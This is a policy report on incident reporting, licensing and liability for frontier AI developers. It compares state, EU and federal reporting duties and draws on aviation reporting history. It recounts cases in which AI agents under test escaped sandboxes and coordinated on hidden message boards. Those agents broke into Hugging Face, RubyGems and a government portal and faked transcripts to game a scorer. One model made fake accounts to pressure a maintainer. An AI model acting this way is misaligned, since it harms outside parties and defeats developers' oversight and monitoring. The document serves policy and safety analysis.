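# Incident reporting, licensing and personal liability for the people who build frontier AI

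## Three policy options and the people they would bind

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed three ways to make those builders answerable for what their models do. The first would require them to report serious incidents to a public authority. The second would require them to hold a licence before they build or release a model. The third would impose legal consequences when they act badly, in some versions on individuals personally. A country could adopt all three, but they take effect at different stages of a model's development and use, and they bind different people.

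### From training to release

Laws usually define a frontier developer as a company that trains models above a set level of training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Some add a revenue test to exclude small firms and universities. One bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

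A model begins with a training run, in which engineers first have a neural network learn from an enormous body of text. Then, in a phase called reinforcement learning, they set it tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Testing overlaps with training. In an evaluation, staff measure what the model can do, including harmful tasks such as breaking into a computer network, to judge which safeguards it will need. Many of these tests run the model as an agent, meaning it can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The developer confines the agents to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should keep them from affecting anything outside.

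Such tests are one form of internal use, which means running a model inside the company for research, testing or coding without releasing it to the public. Some models are never released. Release comes last, when the developer opens the model to customers or publishes it for download.

Different people decide at each step. Research engineers set up the runs and tests, including what a model can access and how long it may keep trying. Safety and security teams study the results, respond to alarms and recommend limits. Managers assign staff and set dates. Executives choose what to release, when, and how much to spend on safeguards. The board of directors hires and oversees the executives, and normally has little involvement in any particular run. Job titles and the power to halt a run vary between companies, so outsiders can rarely tell from an organisation chart who could have prevented a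 given accident.

### Reporting, licensing and liability

Reporting is a duty to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. An event that triggers this duty is a reportable incident, which California calls a "critical safety incident" and the EU calls a "serious incident". A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The authority learns much more if the law covers near misses too.

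A licence is permission given in advance, which an authority can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. A developer licence allows a company to build or release frontier models. Model approval covers a single model, which officials examine before deciding whether to clear it. Professional licences belong to individuals, such as doctors and airline pilots, who can lose them for misconduct. Some proposals would extend this system to AI engineers.

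Liability means legal consequences for harm or wrongdoing. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Both belong to civil law, and *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) objects that damages "only move money between two parties" and carry no judgment about whether the conduct was wrong. A criminal conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can come with court orders, such as requiring the company to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme.

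Most liability falls only on the employer. Personal liability puts civil, regulatory or criminal consequences on a named individual, even one who did not commit the violation. A responsible officer is a manager who can be held liable for a violation because they had the authority to prevent it. Slabe points to two US Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), that upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, though officers had a defence if they could show they were powerless to prevent it. Legislators can soften any of these rules with a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to those who meet a stated condition such as prompt reporting or certification.

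The measures differ in whether they act before or after harm, and in whether they bind the company, the model or the person. Most of the bills now before Congress bind companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would set national standards for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table gives one example for each combination.

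| Whom it binds | Before harm | After an incident or harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Developer licence: no frontier training or release without permission | Duty to report a serious incident, as in the FRONTIER Act |
| The model | Model approval: officials examine one model before its release | Order to restrict or shut down one model, as in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| The person | Professional licence for engineers who do certain work | Conviction of a responsible officer, as in *United States v. Park* |

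The table's categories overlap. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order steps of rising severity, from throttling a model to shutting it down, and a company that disobeyed a shutdown order could have to pay up to $20 million a day. A serious enough threat would justify such an order even if nobody had been harmed yet. Reporting also belongs in both columns, since a report follows one event and is mainly useful for preventing the next. Liability applies after harm, but its supporters mostly want it because it encourages people to take care beforehand. The rows overlap too, because convicting a company also affects people. Slabe notes that shareholders lose capital and officers' careers suffer.

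### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents under test escaped their sandboxes, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without any human directing them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release, and a smaller part to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that took effect only at release would therefore not have covered the model mainly responsible.

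The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a file service they all used. Over the following weeks agents turned the service into a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the file service down. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. But the leaders of that response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed.

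By 8 July the agents had a new board. On 9 July one of them broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. On 10 July another found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and shared them, and the next day agents got into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Between 13 and 19 July agents also got into OpenAI's research network, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

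For about a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sequence. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched its data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

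OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly took part, even though their written reasoning often described the activity as unethical and outside their task. Some refused. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning: "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

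The three investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and OpenAI gave them over a thousand unedited transcripts. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, or the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their figures on the agents are therefore fairly reliable. What OpenAI's staff knew and did matters more for liability, but the public evidence on that comes from OpenAI and the press.

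The agents were trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues instead emphasize that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make the answers look honestly won. OpenAI's account includes this motive too, and adds that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents feared. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar tricks, which would matter to a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

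People's decisions had made the break-in possible. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it puts around released models, and its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not cover the tests. The company says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff improved the monitoring afterward, knowing what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence of what the tools available in July would have caught.

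Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that, by employees' account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now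 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Other developers had similar incidents. The news prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs, and it found three intrusions into outside systems that it had not noticed. A misunderstanding had left the test environments unsealed. By late September Anthropic had reported four intrusions, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta disclosed a test incident in August, and 凤凰网 also names Google.

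Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the repairs instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls, and on 24 August Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Slabe also cites a Lawfare analysis, published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that arguably none of the new state AI laws had required anyone to report the incident.

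### Where the United States stands in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier developers. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have adopted frontier AI laws with reporting duties, some already in force and others still to come. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act would override all three laws where they overlap with it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed mostly mirror what companies already do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a federal review of some models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as voluntary.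 The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary.

Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term for AI that President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, in training and in deployment, and prevent them from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should do the same. An independent board committee should receive reports from all these groups and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to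 meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duty, so a company or manager does not break the law by ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories and the administration read the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the task as complete. In the table, the accord belongs in the company row, mostly in the left-hand column. The reports it calls for go to the company's own directors, and none of its four layers involves a public authority.

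## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

Unlike the White House accord, a reporting law obliges companies to inform a public authority. Its drafters must decide which events trigger the duty, how much harm they must have caused, who must report, to whom and by when, who else may read the report, and how much a company is fined for failing to report. The trigger and the harm threshold matter most, because the authority may never hear of an event that falls outside them, however short the deadline or large the fine.

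### Five reporting duties

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during the incidents of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalized New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 had become law by mid-July, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* gives it the same effective date as the RAISE Act.

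In the European Union, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and notes that Meta declined to sign. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add a federal reporting duty.

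The table's American entries follow four legal texts: SB 53's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces; the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026); the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the July print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The New York penalty comes from a clause that the State Senate quotes in a later bill.

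| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident": stolen weights, catastrophe, loss of control, deception of the developer | Same | Same | "Serious incident"; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Same four headings as the states |
| Harm needed | Death or injury, except for deception | Same | Same | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | None for stolen weights or loss of control |
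| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market, unless exempted | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
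| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate rule | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; yearly totals from 2027 | Exempt; yearly totals from 2028 | Exempt; yearly totals from 2029 | Confidential under Article 78 | Need-to-know access; yearly totals from 2028 |
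| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

All frontier developers in the three states must report, but the states can fine only the large ones, which in California and Illinois means companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking those fines. The FRONTIER Act has no such gap. The state fines are small for large developers, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

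The deadlines also start at different moments. California counts from the day a developer discovers the incident. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its own conclusion. If each duty had applied from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, a report would have been due on 23 July under a 72-hour rule, on 25 July under the Code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches, and on 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so a shorter deadline running from 20 July would have made little difference.

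A prompt report can still contain very little information. The state laws require the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement", and their reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Amending a report is optional. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what such a report would have left unanswered after the Hugging Face incident: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. The EU's Code requires far more. A signatory must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events, update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident stays open, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The FRONTIER Act starts from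 the short state list but lets officials require further information by regulation.

### The wording of the triggers

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in identical terms, as Arnold and Llerena point out. It can be any of four things:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who has them can run the model.)
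- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
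- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under these terms, a foreign government could copy a model's weights and the developer would normally owe no report until somebody was hurt. That fits poorly with the stated purpose of New York's own law. The legislature wrote in its findings, which the New York State Senate publishes with the text, that reporting exists so that the government can monitor effectively if threatening capabilities emerge. The FRONTIER Act keeps the four headings but drops the words about death and injury from two of them, so stolen weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody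 was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, however, so the scope of the duty would depend heavily on how officials and courts interpret the term.

Legislators wrote the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident for "AI systems", which are models set up for some use, rather than for models themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act at first covered only systems, and that legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They left the definition unchanged. It covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition excludes a break-in that destroys no equipment.

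The European Commission has tried to fix this without amending the Act. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the Code does much the same. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and says it will follow its own reading. A company that relied on the literal text would therefore be taking a real risk.

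### Four incidents of 2026

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European AI Office. LawAI argues that the reporting duty covered the incident, because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model as an example of a breach, which implies that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. It was less clear whether the Act applied to the models at all. The Act essentially covers models on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, just before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The Code's test is whether a model's involvement led to the breach "directly or indirectly", so Sol's smaller role was probably enough to require a report, which then had to include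 the research model to be useful.

In California only the deception clause could apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena, who analyzed the clause in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve their tasks. The evaluation exception probably did not help the company, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on an outside business. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk looked hardest to satisfy, given the limited losses.

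Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed to make their answers look honestly obtained, and LawAI adds that some successfully faked their own transcripts. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and this incident involved both, though not on a catastrophic scale. A lawyer could defend either reading, which is a problem because a company must apply the rule to itself within days. It is also uncertain whether the research model used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If it did not, SB 53 did not cover that model's conduct at all. The same compute question would arise under the FRONTIER Act, but "loss of control" fits what the agents did.

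The RubyGems incident had come first, in May. RubyGems is the public registry from which programmers download packages of code for the Ruby language. OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Whether the incident was reportable in the EU depends on the meaning of "serious" and "breach", and a company can argue that an attempted theft is not a breach until it succeeds. California's SB 53 counts deception only when it is used "against the frontier developer". Packages that trick Ruby programmers do not meet that test, so the law required a report only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, and in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on whether OpenAI had meant its agents to be able to publish packages.

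In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a nonpublic portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI admitted this only after the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, and has not said whether it reported the matter to the AI Office. The agents did get in this time, and the target was a closed government health system, so it is easier to argue that the incident was "serious" than it was for RubyGems. The infrastructure clause would still not apply without an "irreversible disruption". If only unreleased models took part, OpenAI could again say that the Act did not cover them, and more easily this time because the target was outside the EU. The result under California law is the same as for RubyGems. None of the five duties would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because they all require reports to an authority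 over the developer, not to the victim.

In the fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July it gave the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, so the institute's role would not by itself have freed Anthropic from the duty to report. But the case does not meet the law's harm threshold, and the words "against the frontier developer" exclude the fake accounts because they were aimed at the maintainer. In the EU, malicious code that does no damage looks more like a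 near miss than a serious breach.

The FRONTIER Act might cover such a test, because the bill does not specify whose control "loss of control" refers to, and its definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading a user as well as the developer. The 72 hours would start only when Anthropic learned the facts. Neither the bill's reporting clause nor the state laws require an outside tester such as the institute to pass those facts on, although all four texts let members of the public file their own reports. Under the Illinois law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not owe the public report due at release. This does not change its duty to report incidents.

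### Actual harm or near misses

A rule that requires reports only after actual harm is easy to obey and apply, but legislators learn very little from it. An accident with more than 50 casualties would be in the news before any developer had filed a report. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer currently needs certain information to know whether to report, when reports should produce that information.

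LawAI recommends that California require developers to report when a model circumvents their controls, whether or not harm results. The Hugging Face timeline supports this. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, so under that rule and the existing 15-day deadline, Cal OES would have had a report by mid-June. It is doubtful that the office could have acted on it, because nothing in SB 53 authorises it to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. LawAI would therefore let the office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish findings, and would require developers to keep evidence for five years.

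The main objection to broad reporting duties is the volume of reports. Arnold and Llerena recount METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such episode were reportable, a state emergency office would have to search through a very large number of reports for the dangerous ones. Broad duties can also penalise diligence, since the developer that monitors its agents most closely finds the most to report. LawAI would therefore require every developer to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that none gains an advantage by not looking. Arnold and Llerena would allow slower, periodic and partly anonymised reports for all but the most severe events, with only a brief notice at first if a full report would interfere with repairs.

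These proposals come from one source. Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at LawAI, has said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient".

A reporting trigger can be broad and still clear if it rests on observable events. Officials can establish whether an agent left its sandbox or somebody copied the weights. They will have much more trouble establishing whether an event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and a developer that prefers not to report can always conclude that it did not. LawAI therefore builds most of its proposed definition from observable events, including any autonomous cyberattack by a model. That would plainly cover the Hugging Face and Australian portal incidents, and very probably RubyGems and the UK test. The definition also covers near misses and anything else that, in the developer's opinion, bears materially on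 public safety, public health or national security. Relying on the developer's opinion creates little legal uncertainty for an honest company, but it is weak against a dishonest one because a prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed.

Any list of reportable events will soon be incomplete, so LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to add categories by regulation, while keeping the existing ones in statute. The federal FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. LawAI expects models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to surpass today's frontier soon as training becomes more efficient. A capable model could then fall outside the federal duty because it was trained with too little compute. LawAI would avoid this by attaching the duty to the developer, so that a company with one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any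 of its general-purpose models.

### Internal use

None of the American texts limits incident reports to released models, and the SB 53 form even has a field for internal use. The injury requirement and the wording of the deception clause made it doubtful that California required the Hugging Face report, so a legislature that wanted to cover internal tests would not need a new chapter on them. By contrast, the EU guidelines cover a wide range of cyber incidents, but the condition about the EU market may exclude the models that matter most.

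Developers have reasons to resist reporting on unreleased models. Reports could expose trade secrets and research plans, and engineers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to measure it. The state definition already excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, which seems a reasonable way to protect that work. An exemption for everything before release is much harder to justify. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company is likely to be the first user of its own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, and that outsiders cannot see what those models do. Some scholars read the AI Act as applying from the start of development to any model intended for the EU market, with enforcement beginning only at launch. That reading would still leave out models that a developer never intends to sell.

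LawAI suggests a reporting duty for purely internal models when they have a foreseeable and substantial impact within the EU, but concedes that the Act may not support such a broad reading. In one possible example, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and used it as another covert message board.

Large developers in the three states must also send regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. These summaries can alert officials to a danger before an incident occurs. However, LawAI objects that the Californian version lets developers summarise whatever assessments they chose to make, so a company that makes fewer assessments discloses less. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on prescribed risks, plus an update within 24 hours when a risk rises substantially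 above the level last reported.

### Who may read the reports

Reports under all five duties are confidential, and the public gets at most anonymised yearly totals. Some of this secrecy is necessary. A report may describe a weakness that other attackers could exploit before anyone repairs it, or reveal how a developer trains its models. Companies will also write more frankly to an official than to the public.

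Other developers are among those harmed, because Cal OES and California's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to another company whose sandbox has the same flaw. In California, the summaries of internal-use risk may not be shared even that widely. New York's office can send both kinds of document to other governmental entities at its discretion, which is more sensible, because a state financial regulator can do little by itself about a threat to national security. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports. In Europe, Article 78(5) of the AI Act permits the Commission to share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, so American officials could in theory learn about an American company's accident from the Commission.

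Arnold and Llerena want more to become public. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, academics, rival companies' staff and hobbyists were asking the questions an investigator would have asked, which they could do only because OpenAI had chosen to publish. Disclosure can also be partial. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability, followed by anonymised findings for everyone else. Anonymity will be weak in an industry with so few companies, but the technical lesson would still become public.

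### Reports so far, and pending changes

No authority has published a count of the incidents that developers have reported. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the office's portal, where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. According to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office must submit its first annual report to the legislature on 1 January 2027. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. That is a press release arguing for stricter rules, not a careful count. Still, if the annual report shows that Cal OES received only a handful of reports, that will suggest that most of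 these incidents fell outside the definition or that developers did not report them.

California's politicians have largely accepted that the trigger is too narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signed SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls it a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Newsom ordered work on tougher rules that revived parts of SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). LawAI notes that the order called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include losses of control like the Hugging Face breach.

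The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. According to Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

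Congress could undo that work, since the FRONTIER Act's override of the state laws would presumably reach any wider definition that California adopts in the meantime. *Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that the bill has no severability clause tying the override to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency sections, the states could remain barred from enforcing theirs, and nobody would have to report anything. The state laws offer a milder solution, as each lets a developer satisfy the state duty by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated as at least equivalent. New York then asks only for copies of the reports.

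The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers in August 2026, after all four incidents, though by then it had expected signatories to follow the Code for a year. It has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". That trust may be weakening. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month, after both disclosed intrusions by their agents.

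## What incident reporting has achieved in other industries

The AI reporting laws are too new to have a track record, but aviation, medicine and nuclear power have collected incident reports for decades. In aviation and nuclear power, reports regularly lead to repairs. American hospitals, however, fail to record about half of the harm their patients suffer, even though Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, requires them to track it.

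### Aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed high ground. The pilots told their company, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021). In December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

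The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following May. The FAA also punishes pilots, and it recognised that this would discourage them from using the programme, so it asked NASA to serve as a third party, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, runs the system, and the FAA provides money and legal protection.

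According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports online or by post. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, choose which ones need full analysis, and sometimes telephone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which shows the reporter's name and the date of receipt, as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Anonymous accounts from fully analysed reports go into a public database.

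If a report describes a hazard, the analysts alert whoever has the authority to fix it, but NASA cannot order anyone to act. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of instructive reports, so people who file reports can see that someone reads them.

The returned strip is valuable because of a promise by the FAA. When the agency learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days, though it may still record the violation. The promise does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or events that reveal a lack of competence, and it does not protect pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

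ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 408 every working day, which brought its 48-year total to 2,068,784. Its analysts issued 7,436 alerts in that time, about one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge the X on a disused stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not think the area was in use. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle near a navigation beacon, and promised to correct them by October.

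These are small repairs, and NASA picked them to show the system at its best. They are still good evidence of what near-miss reports can add, because an inspector who checked the Los Angeles markings against the standards would have passed them. Nobody has shown how many accidents ASRS has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure this, because it depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Funding also limits what ASRS staff can learn from the reports. In an older InvestigateWest article, the director of ASRS said its funding had been flat since 1997 and staff fully processed only about 20% of reports.

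According to NASA (2016), ASRS collects reports of the precursors to accidents, which complements the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on accidents themselves. An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. Its investigators examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, and the board then publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone or write regulations, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An ASRS report is one person's unverified account. Aviation needs thousands of these short reports to find problems, such as confusing signs, that a few thorough investigations would miss, but it needs the investigations to explain crashes.

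### Hospitals

ASRS cannot measure how many incidents go unreported, but the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done so for hospitals. His investigators used patients' records to establish how much harm had occurred, then asked the hospitals how much of it their own systems had captured.

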